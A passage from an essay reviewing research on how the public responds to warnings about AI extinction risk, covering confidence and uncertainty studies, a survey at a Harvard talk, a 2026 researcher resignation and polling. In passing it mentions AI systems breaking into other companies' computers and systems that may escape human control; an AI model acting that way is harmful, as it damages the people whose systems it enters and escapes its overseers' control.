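Soares bases his claim about embarrassment on his own conversations, but psychologists have tested a similar claim. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare financial advisers who estimated the chances that stocks would rise. People tended to prefer an adviser whose estimates were too extreme over one whose estimates were accurate, and to think the overconfident adviser knew more. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic. Listeners can't see what an adviser knows, so they use the adviser's confidence as a sign of it.

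The advantage depends on the speaker not being shown to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged witnesses in a trial and at first found the confident ones more credible. When an error was exposed, it hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail, and the less confident witness could end up more credible. Once people can check a speaker's accuracy, they seem to judge the speaker by whether their confidence matches it.

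In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confident advisers were penalized when they turned out to be inaccurate. But when information about past accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether they were right or wrong, and people were less interested in buying the record of an adviser who sounded sure. Warnings about extinction fit this second case fairly well, since nobody can check them until it is too late. Sounding confident would help a false warning as much as a true one, and it would also help an expert who says there is nothing to worry about.

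Two later papers suggest how a warning might be both confident and honest. *Is overconfidence a social liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence shown in manner. Both kinds helped at first. After poor performance came to light, people who had expressed confidence in words were viewed less favorably than cautious people. Those who had shown it only in their manner were still viewed more favorably, unless their manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. *Do people inherently dislike uncertain advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reported eleven studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability. If these results carry over, someone can give an uncertain estimate in a firm voice and keep most of the benefit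 of confidence, which is close to what Soares recommends in his footnotes. But the participants were judging advisers on matters such as sports and stocks, which most of them probably found less strange than human extinction.

People who warn about AI put their credibility most at risk when they give dates. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, expects that if 2027 passes without upheaval, some commentators will call everyone who thought upheaval possible "discredited" and dismiss all later warnings too. He thinks some loss of credibility would be fair, about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, given that Silver had put Donald Trump's chances higher than others did. A speaker who gave a probability and a range of dates can reply that the forecast allowed for this outcome. Someone who said flatly that AI would kill everyone within three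 years can't say that, and will be like a confident witness proved wrong when the third year ends.

### The Harvard event

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard, and the audience filled in a survey before and after it. He analysed the answers with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and moderated the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports one of the few measurements of how a live audience reacts to a blunt warning about AI.

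Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising objections collected from colleagues and from AI safety researchers, such as whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys.

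The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, or from 50 to 70 percent using the midpoints. It overstates the change because a few people near the middle can move it a whole range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
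|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The newcomers' estimates moved most, and all nine newcomers who changed their answer went up. This is unlikely to be chance, since it would happen only once in 512 tries if each person were equally likely to go either way. The experts' result is weak evidence by comparison. Two of the ten went down, and two people moving at random would both go down one time in four. The experts also rated their own expertise. Still, none of them raised their estimate after hearing an hour of the argument.

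Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. A sceptic could attribute it to the confidence heuristic, since the newcomers knew little and had spent an hour with a very confident speaker.

Several features of the survey limit what can be concluded from it. People chose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. One of the two researchers was the speaker, whose institute exists to argue for the talk's conclusion. Anonymous answers make deliberate flattery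 less likely, though Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some participants may still have felt social pressure.

The survey's main limitation is that it had no control group that heard a hedged version of the talk or a talk on something else, so it can show that estimates rose during the event but not that bluntness raised them. Both sides of the debate can also cite the format as support, because the blunt talk took up less than a quarter of the hour and Soares spent most of the rest responding to objections. Experiments on two-sided messages suggest that responding to objections would also raise estimates. Participants answered no questions about trust, anger or what they intended to do.

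### The resignation that millions read

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his case was more specific than the headlines. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

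Coxon also made the same complaint as Soares, from inside the industry. Indulge Express's *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as writing that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit their fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, then backed him in public. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

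Coxon's post had over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that week. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that it had 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as the post in which Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so these figures measure its reach and not whether people believed it.

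Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to 2 trillion dollars. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that the resignation was a coordinated release. The partisan newsletter amuseonx supports his claim in *Follow the Power*, noting that *The Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's first post and that three people from AI policy groups shared the thread within 15 minutes.

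Arranging publicity in advance is common and doesn't make a warning insincere. The theory that the warnings were marketing also fits poorly with the financial evidence. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owned some in OpenAI. He also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation that the furore would force the company to amend its paperwork, accept a lower price or postpone the sale. Investors bought the shares in the end, according to Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, so the warnings did not scare them off, but this doesn't show that the warnings were meant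 to attract them.

President Trump dismissed the concerns as "a hoax", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

The episode is good evidence that a blunt warning can reach an enormous audience, but not that bluntness was the reason. Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk had been giving similar odds for years, as Axios notes, without anything like this response. Coxon had just given up a job, AI systems had recently broken into other companies' computers, and organised campaigners were ready to pass the message on. Nobody counts the many blunt posts about AI that get almost no attention.

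It's unclear from polls whether blunt warnings have changed minds. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of September that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (2026) had reported almost the same share, 55 percent, in March.

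Polls about extinction are harder to compare because their questions and samples differ so much. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters from May and June 2026 in which only 27 percent thought extinction likely. A few days after Coxon's post, 17 percent of adults said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 percent saw a significant risk, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The combined 37 percent is higher than Jain's 27 and lower than YouGov's 53, but neither comparison can show whether the warning worked or backfired.

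### What 10 percent means inside a laboratory and outside

Hubinger's post was the more explosive of the two, according to Axios, though it was not especially blunt by the usual standards. He wrote "could", presented the figure as a probability and as his own opinion, and conceded that his employer had no plan. A reader could have taken the figure to mean up to a 90 percent chance of survival, but people heard a senior safety researcher saying that his company's product might kill them.

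Axios explains the gap by saying that researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect". In that dialect, a p(doom) is a degree of belief. A researcher who finds both the arguments for catastrophe and some of the replies plausible, and can't settle the matter, may say 10 percent. Colleagues compare these numbers, and "more than 10" can sound moderate beside Hinton's 10 to 20 percent or the 25 percent chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given of things going "really, really badly".

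People outside the AI field compare estimates of its risk with the risks they accept from other products. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Passengers would get off the plane without asking whether the estimate was well calibrated.

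This is partly a misreading. Boeing could base such a figure on tests and crash records, but Hubinger had nothing comparable. He was also not talking about the chatbots people already use. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he gave a personal view, not his employer's, and later said that the risk from current models was low.

But much of the alarm is still justified after these corrections. An equally careful researcher might put the figure at 2 percent or 40, but either is far more than anyone accepts from an airliner, so the uncertainty is no reason to relax. Even 10 percent, spread evenly over the decade, is about 1 percent a year for everyone alive. And people who don't work at AI companies can't refuse this risk the way an airline passenger can refuse to board.

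A number can therefore make a warning both more precise and more alarming. Someone who reads that AI "could" kill everyone has to guess the probability, and may well guess that it is close to zero. "More than 10 percent" rules out that guess. Speakers who want to be measured often give a probability because it admits doubt. It does so in a laboratory, but in public it may frighten people more than "could" would have.

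## The case that the speaker and the audience matter more than the wording

Hubinger's post alarmed people largely because of who wrote it. Few people would have noticed the same sentence from a novelist. Some researchers go much further and think people react to a warning mainly according to who gives it, what they already believe and what they suspect the speaker wants. If so, the choice between "could" and "will" that campaigners argue over is one of their less important ones.

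### The same two paragraphs about nanotechnology

The best-known evidence concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes three experiments by Yale Law School's Cultural Cognition Project. In December 2006 the group surveyed about 1,850 Americans. Although 81 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, 89 percent had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The best predictor of that opinion was whether nanotechnology made them feel good or bad.

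The researchers gave 350 of these people two short paragraphs before asking for their views. One listed benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments, and the other listed risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. The paragraphs did not change people's views on average, but people with different values moved in opposite directions, as the table shows. Scores run from 1 to 4, and a higher score means seeing more benefit relative to risk.

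| Values | No information | Two paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists (prize markets and personal initiative) | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians (put collective needs first) | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs (favour authority and fixed roles) | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians (favour equal relations) | 2.67 | 2.58 |

The researchers explain this by cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values. People find it easier to believe that an activity is safe if they admire it. Those who admire business also have a reason to doubt that it is dangerous, because the danger would justify restrictions. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) uses the result to reject the "familiarity hypothesis", the idea that people would view nanotechnology more favorably as they learned about it.

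A second experiment, in 2007, tested the effect of the speaker. People read one argument for suspending nanotechnology until scientists knew more about its risks and another for continuing in the meantime, much like the dispute over halting AI development. The researchers attributed the arguments to fictional policy experts whose values readers could recognise. Groups with different values became more divided when experts who shared their values argued for the side they already leaned towards and experts with opposing values argued for the other. When the experts swapped sides, the groups swapped too. When the experts' values had no consistent link to their positions, the split disappeared.

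This strongly supports the speaker view, because identical arguments produced opposite reactions. It also suggests that a campaign may do more to prevent a split by finding people with very different values to give the same warning than by rewriting the warning.

The evidence that facts alone divide people is weaker. The gap between individualists and communitarians changed by 0.27 points on a four-point scale, and only 350 people read the paragraphs. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and so make significance easier to reach. Even then, the result for hierarchs and egalitarians missed the usual 5 percent threshold. Liberals and conservatives reversed order in the first experiment, but the gap between them did not widen in the second.

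Critics also complain that the theory never clearly defines culture and confuses it with values, worldviews and political ideology, according to *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review of the field. *Contested science*, a later study of nanotechnology and climate change, found that people with better insight into how well they interpret evidence were less likely to polarise, so values alone don't explain polarisation.

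A more important limitation for warnings is that the Yale group tested balanced information, whereas warnings are usually one-sided. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* describes a telephone experiment in which people heard one of ten descriptions of nanotechnology. Those that covered only the risks or only the benefits did change how people weighed the two.

### Scientists, journalists and AI

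The experts in the 2007 experiment had values that readers could recognise. A speaker's job title alone may matter much less. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) reported an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read nothing, and the rest read one of four short texts. Two optimistic texts estimated that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and two pessimistic texts warned that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country. One text of each kind credited a scientific source and the other a news article.

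Participants then rated AI's expected effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved the rating from that average.

| Message | Scientific source | News article |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Pessimistic | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The text's claims made a difference of about 50 points, while the source made a difference of about 2 at most. Of the many other outcomes, the source affected only how much people preferred a fridge with AI.

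This finding doesn't refute the view that the speaker matters. The versions differed by only a few words, and the news articles also reported researchers' estimates. Neither source displayed its values or had anything to sell, so readers had little reason to trust one more than the other. They also seem to have started with weak opinions, since readers of every text felt slightly less informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing.

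People may also see AI scientists differently from other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a national panel of American adults to rate several kinds of scientist from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The competence scores were much closer, at 3.65 and 3.91, so people seem to doubt AI scientists' character more than their knowledge.

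Walter and colleagues attribute the poorer opinion of AI scientists mainly to a belief that their work has unintended consequences, although the gap in trustworthiness was slightly larger. The survey didn't ask about warnings, so it is unclear how this opinion affects responses to them. An AI scientist who says that the systems may escape control is confirming what many people already suspect, so someone who distrusts AI scientists might believe the warning but dislike the person giving it, or might dismiss anything AI scientists say. The survey also didn't distinguish researchers at companies from those at universities.

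### Do scientists lose trust by taking sides?

Many scientists fear that going beyond their findings to call for action, such as a law or a halt to AI development, damages their credibility, but experiments only partly support this. Janssen and Jucks (2023) summarise several of these experiments in *The Impact of Communicating Advocacy and Scientific Uncertainty on a Scientist's Trustworthiness*. Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland found that telling people to change their own behaviour to limit climate change reduced trust in scientists, but recommending policies did not. Cologna and colleagues found that a scientist who openly supported climate protests was no less credible than one who declined to. Beall and colleagues found that the effect depends on the policy's popularity, and that advocating a widely supported policy may even raise credibility.

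Janssen and Jucks then tested whether admitting uncertainty would protect an advocate's trustworthiness. In May 2022, a German sample of 503 people read an interview with a scientist about further COVID-19 vaccinations. The scientist said either that their job was to inform people or that it was to help shape public decisions. In half the interviews, the scientist also mentioned limits and gaps in the evidence. Readers rated the scientist on three parts of trustworthiness, each out of 7.

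| Rating | Informs, admits gaps | Advocates, admits gaps | Informs, no gaps mentioned | Advocates, no gaps mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.90 | 5.65 | 5.14 | 5.22 |
| Integrity | 5.93 | 5.64 | 5.30 | 5.19 |
| Benevolence | 5.79 | 5.45 | 5.23 | 5.09 |

Advocacy significantly lowered only perceived benevolence, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had expected that admitting gaps would turn advocacy into an advantage, but its negative effect was much the same with or without the admission.

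But admitting gaps raised all three ratings by roughly half a standard deviation. As a result, the advocate who admitted gaps was rated more benevolent (5.45) than the neutral scientist who didn't (5.23). Advocates have good reason to admit uncertainty, even though people will still see them as advocates.

*Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that a scientist's statements about controversial risks affect the political views people attribute to that scientist. This complicates the claim that the speaker matters more than the message, because the audience works out the speaker's values partly from the message.

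### The charge that doom is a sales pitch

When someone who works at an AI company warns about AI, people usually suspect the motive is money. In his 2026 *Fortune* article *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies that have raised enormous sums must convince people their technology is enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He jokes that if AI can do that, it can surely handle some work emails. He quotes Coxon, who insists that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt", and replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising.

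Serazio says that this holds whether or not anyone intends it, so proving that a speaker is sincere doesn't refute him. For the same reason, his argument doesn't show whether the danger is real. A drug company's warning about a lethal side effect may also suggest that the drug is strong, but patients should still read the label.

It is also unclear whether warnings of doom help sell AI. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, accuses the industry of "fearmongering" too, but he thinks it has driven people away. Opinion polls fit his view better for ordinary customers, since few Americans are enthusiastic about AI. Serazio's theory is more plausible for investors, who may want to own a powerful technology even if it frightens them.

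The companies have responded in different ways. Hubinger insisted that he and his colleagues meant what they said. In TechRadar's *'This is not fun and games…'*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, criticises "Doomers" for their dark view of humanity, but also blames AI companies for announcing extreme things that "haven't come to fruition". He thinks the industry should explain much better how AI will benefit families and society.

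Lehane's advice would change the tone, but a suspicious listener who took a blunt warning as an advertisement for the product's power could just as easily take a mild one as reassurance to buyers that the product is safe. A company that stopped talking about extinction would invite accusations that it was hiding the danger to protect sales. If someone believes that everything a company says is motivated by money, replacing "will" with "may" gives them no reason to change their mind.

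Evidence that the speaker sacrifices something by issuing the warning might give them one. Coxon could point to the Anthropic shares he had given up. An executive could ask for a law that would delay their own company's next model, and keep asking when it looked likely to pass. Soares's complaint about mild demands also applies here.

### How worried people are, and how divided

Most Americans are already uneasy about AI, though people who warn about it often speak as though the public were complacent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, published in August 2026, reports a June survey of 3,488 Americans. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. Seventy-one percent expected AI to reduce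 the number of jobs over the next two decades, and 5 percent expected it to add jobs.

Young people's views have changed most recently. Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) cites Pew data showing that 31 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 39 percent in 2024 and 55 percent in 2026. They used to be the most optimistic age group. The surveys predate Coxon's resignation and covered daily life and jobs, not extinction.

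Views are similar in Europe. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Among those who had read no message about AI, 66 percent expected it to cut jobs and 24 percent expected it to create them. About 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

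So far, worries about AI divide Americans along party lines much less than climate change does. In Walter and colleagues' American surveys, political ideology explained 31 percent of the variation in how people rated climate science, but only 7 percent for AI science in 2024 and 2 percent in 2025. Battiston and colleagues cite a November 2025 Pew report that found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI in daily life, although they differed on regulation.

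The survey in three countries included an experiment that is directly relevant to the nanotechnology findings. Participants read either a statement by a fictitious politician or no statement. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two and called the future uncertain.

The statements mostly moved people away from what they already thought, the opposite of the pattern for nanotechnology. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mainly among people who started out optimistic, and the optimistic statement reduced support for intervention only among those who started out pessimistic. Effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. The researchers also compared how many people supported optimistic and pessimistic petitions, and concluded that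 the statements had made opinion less polarised overall.

The statements did, however, increase polarisation among some groups, including people over 65 and those who already disliked technology. The effects on policy views had also vanished when the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later. Still, the experiment suggests that most people do not yet see claims about AI as partisan. If that changes, the speaker's identity will probably matter more.

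### Hostility to what?

"People are hostile" can mean that they dislike AI, that they dislike AI companies, or that they dislike the people who warn about it. Writers often confuse these. Tangermann, for example, treats Pew Research Center's figures as a measure of the industry's public image, but Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life and what it would do to jobs. The poll can't show whether people blame the companies or were put off by the companies' own warnings. Among Americans aged 30 and over, Pew found that concern rose mainly in the first two years after 2021, so the blunt warnings of 2025 and 2026 can't explain most of the increase in that group.

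Walter and colleagues' trust ratings come closer to measuring hostility to the industry, but they cover all AI scientists, including those outside it. The evidence of hostility to people who warn about AI is even weaker. Lehane's attack on "Doomers" and President Trump's dismissal of the concerns as a hoax are the reactions of two powerful men, one of whom works for a company that sells AI. None of these surveys measured what ordinary people think of campaigners.

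When researchers test a warning, it matters whether readers come away liking AI less or liking the person who gave the warning less. A campaigner who wants a halt will count a lower opinion of AI as a success, but a lower opinion of the campaigner as a problem. The two reactions may even conflict. Someone angry with AI companies may welcome a warning from an outsider but scoff at the same words from an executive.

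### Changing the words and keeping the speaker

Several of these experiments found that rewriting a message changed people's reactions even when the speaker and audience stayed the same, so those two factors can't be all that matters. The clearest example is the Brodeur experiment, in which pessimistic and optimistic texts from the same kind of source moved similar groups of people 50 points apart. But those texts made different claims, so the result shows that content matters but doesn't show whether tone does.

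In the Yale group's third nanotechnology experiment, in April 2008, 1,600 Americans considered the same balanced information alongside different uses of nanotechnology. Mentioning consumer goods made individualists see more benefit and their opponents see more risk, while mentioning pollution monitoring did the reverse. Emphasising that nanotechnology could reduce other dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater, made people more afraid of nanotechnology, apparently because the arsenic frightened them. Kahan and Rejeski, whose work is the main support for the speaker view, concluded that research on how to frame messages was the most urgent need.

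The politician's statements in Battiston and colleagues' experiment come closer to a comparison of hedged and unhedged warnings. The pessimistic statement raised support for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The balanced statement also reduced people's willingness to sign any petition by 3.5 points, while the pessimistic one had no clear effect on signing. These results may not be evidence against hedging, because the balanced statement also promised benefits from AI, which a hedged warning need not do. Among the few people who went on to sign a real petition, 52 percent chose the balanced one and 36 percent the pessimistic one. Participants later associated the balanced petition least with anger and fear.

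Janssen and Jucks provide the most direct test of wording. Their scientist had the same job and discussed the same vaccines in every interview. Admitting gaps in the evidence raised trust by more than twice as much as a declared wish to influence policy lowered it, so in that experiment the way the scientist spoke mattered more than their aims. But readers had no reason to suspect a financial motive, and they had all been vaccinated at least once and rated their support for vaccines at 6.4 out of 7. A company executive who admits uncertainty about extinction to people who distrust AI companies may gain much less trust by doing so.

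## Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

People trusted the scientist in Janssen and Jucks' interviews about half a standard deviation more when the scientist admitted gaps in the evidence. Few experiments have found a gain that large. Most have found no clear change, and some have found a loss. Results depend a lot on what the speaker admits and on whether the researchers measured trust in the speaker or belief in the claim.

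### The pooled results

Dries and colleagues pooled 28 studies that compared a message stating some uncertainty with a message stating none. On average, stating uncertainty made no difference to trust in the source, and the effect was not significant in 23 of the 28 studies. Guo and colleagues pooled 71 studies from 43 articles, with 62,895 participants. They looked at more outcomes and analyzed the three kinds of admitted uncertainty separately. The table gives their average effect sizes (d), with an asterisk where they judged the effect significant.

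| What the message admits | Credibility | Attitudes | Intentions to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 0.09* | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Numerical uncertainty | −0.06 | −0.15* | 0.04 |
| Expert disagreement | −0.08 | −0.12* | −0.12 |

"Attitudes" here include beliefs, so that column shows roughly how far readers went along with the message.

The gain in credibility from admitting a knowledge gap is 0.09 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.17), which is too small to contradict Dries and colleagues. A study needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the median study in Guo and colleagues' collection had 380 people in total. Most studies would therefore miss the effect even if it were real. Dries and colleagues also averaged over all kinds of uncertainty. The average of the three credibility figures in the table, weighted by the number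 of comparisons behind each (13, 23 and 12), is −0.02, which is close to zero.

The drops in attitudes don't conflict with the findings of Dries and colleagues, because they concern a different outcome. The drops are also small. By the formula in the first section, a d of −0.15 means that a reader of the uncertain message would be more favourable than a reader of the plain one about 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two messages had the same effect. That figure comes from only three comparisons.

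Dries and colleagues had many criticisms of the studies they pooled. Of the 28 baseline messages, which were meant to express no uncertainty, 18 contained some, in words such as "about" or "maybe", according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026). Comparing some hedging with more hedging will tend to understate its effect. The result did hold in the seven studies with clean baselines, though seven studies can easily miss a small effect.

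Some baseline messages also claimed certainty, while others just didn't mention uncertainty. The second kind is a poor stand-in for a blunt warning such as "Those systems will kill a great many people," which claims certainty. Of the 28 studies, 27 used made-up texts, so readers had no history with the speaker. People who have heard a campaigner for years might react differently.

In 2020, Gustafson and Rice tallied the significant results of 68 experiments from 48 publications. Expert disagreement had negative effects in 17 publications and positive effects in none. Knowledge gaps had positive effects in six and negative effects in seven. In their review, numerical uncertainty had only positive or null effects, although 1995 experiments on chemical hazards found a drop in perceived expertise.

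The review's table lists a loss of credibility for only four of the 17 publications. For most of the others, it lists a loss of certainty, meaning that readers thought the experts were less sure or felt less sure themselves. Becoming less certain is a sensible response to hearing that experts disagree. The two reviews differ on numerical uncertainty partly because of their methods. If three studies each find a small drop that could be due to chance, a tally records three null results, while a meta-analysis can combine them and find a significant drop.

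*The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared all the types of uncertainty in an experiment on 2,247 Americans, using news about climate change, labels on genetically modified food and dangerous machinery. Only expert disagreement did harm, and only when the topic was climate change.

### A range or a vague admission

A speaker can convey uncertainty about a figure by giving a range or by saying in words that it may be inaccurate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared these options in four online experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all.

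In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text gave the number of people out of work as 1,484,000. One group read only that, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average ratings for the three topics together.

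| Rating | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

People noticed the range but hardly trusted the figure less. The vague statement lowered trust in the figure by a full point (d = 0.75) and trust in the report's writers by about a third of a point (d = 0.28). Across all four online experiments, the vague statement lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21, while the range lowered them by 0.15 and 0.03. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that the precision of a range keeps people from seeing the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

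The amount of uncertainty stated made little difference. In the second experiment, readers thought a figure was about equally uncertain whether the text said it could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. Doubling the width of the range also made no clear difference.

The third experiment tested more ways of wording the same uncertainty. People who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was as certain as people who read "116,000" did, and trusted it as much. Giving a range beside a best estimate also did not significantly lower trust, but giving a range with no best estimate lowered trust in the figure by more than a third of a standard deviation. If that carries over to warnings about technology, a researcher who says "10 to 20 percent" might be trusted slightly more for saying "about 15 percent, and probably between 10 and 20".

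In a field test in October 2019, BBC News readers saw one of three versions of an article on the British labour market. The versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 percent, an estimated 3.9 percent, or an estimated 3.9 percent with a range from 3.7 to 4.1. Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those who had seen the range found the figure a little less certain (d = 0.19), but their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not differ significantly from that of other readers.

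None of these admissions changed people's general mood, either. Van der Bles and colleagues take this as evidence that numerical uncertainty doesn't provoke reactance, but they asked only about mood, and someone in a good mood can still think a message is trying to push them around.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a larger follow-up on COVID-19 figures, included more than 10,000 people in 12 countries in its first study. Giving a range again slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered both in the first study, but only trust in the information in the second. The researchers advise against replacing a range with a phrase such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

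All these figures describe the present or the past, and a statistics office can work out their ranges, but a warning is about the future. Lauren Howe and colleagues came closer to testing warnings in an experiment on climate change predictions with 1,174 participants. According to Gustafson and Rice, a range around the prediction made people agree with it more and find its source more credible, but this gain disappeared when the message also admitted knowledge gaps. *How uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility* (2019) concludes that scientists could highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming people with uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

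That advice is awkward for people who warn about AI, because most of their uncertainty is of the second sort. A speaker who followed it would give a range for their p(doom) but leave out the reasons to doubt that range.

### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the remedy

A warning can express doubt about the danger, as in "These systems may escape human control," or about the remedy, as in "A halt might prevent it." The evidence is limited, but people who hear doubt about a remedy seem to become less willing to use it.

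*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes parallel randomised trials in Norway and the United States that tested ways of presenting evidence on whether glasses protect against COVID-19. Participants who learned how uncertain the result was, either in words or from the margin of error, were less likely to say they would wear glasses if cases surged. The researchers call this logical, since people have less reason to do something if they are less sure it helps. The margin of error also made the information seem less trustworthy in one version of the Norwegian trial, but it had no significant effect on perceived trustworthiness in the American trial.

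*Navigating doubt* (2026) found the same for a new medicine. People who read that its benefits were uncertain thought it less effective and were less willing to accept it, whichever source of uncertainty the message gave.

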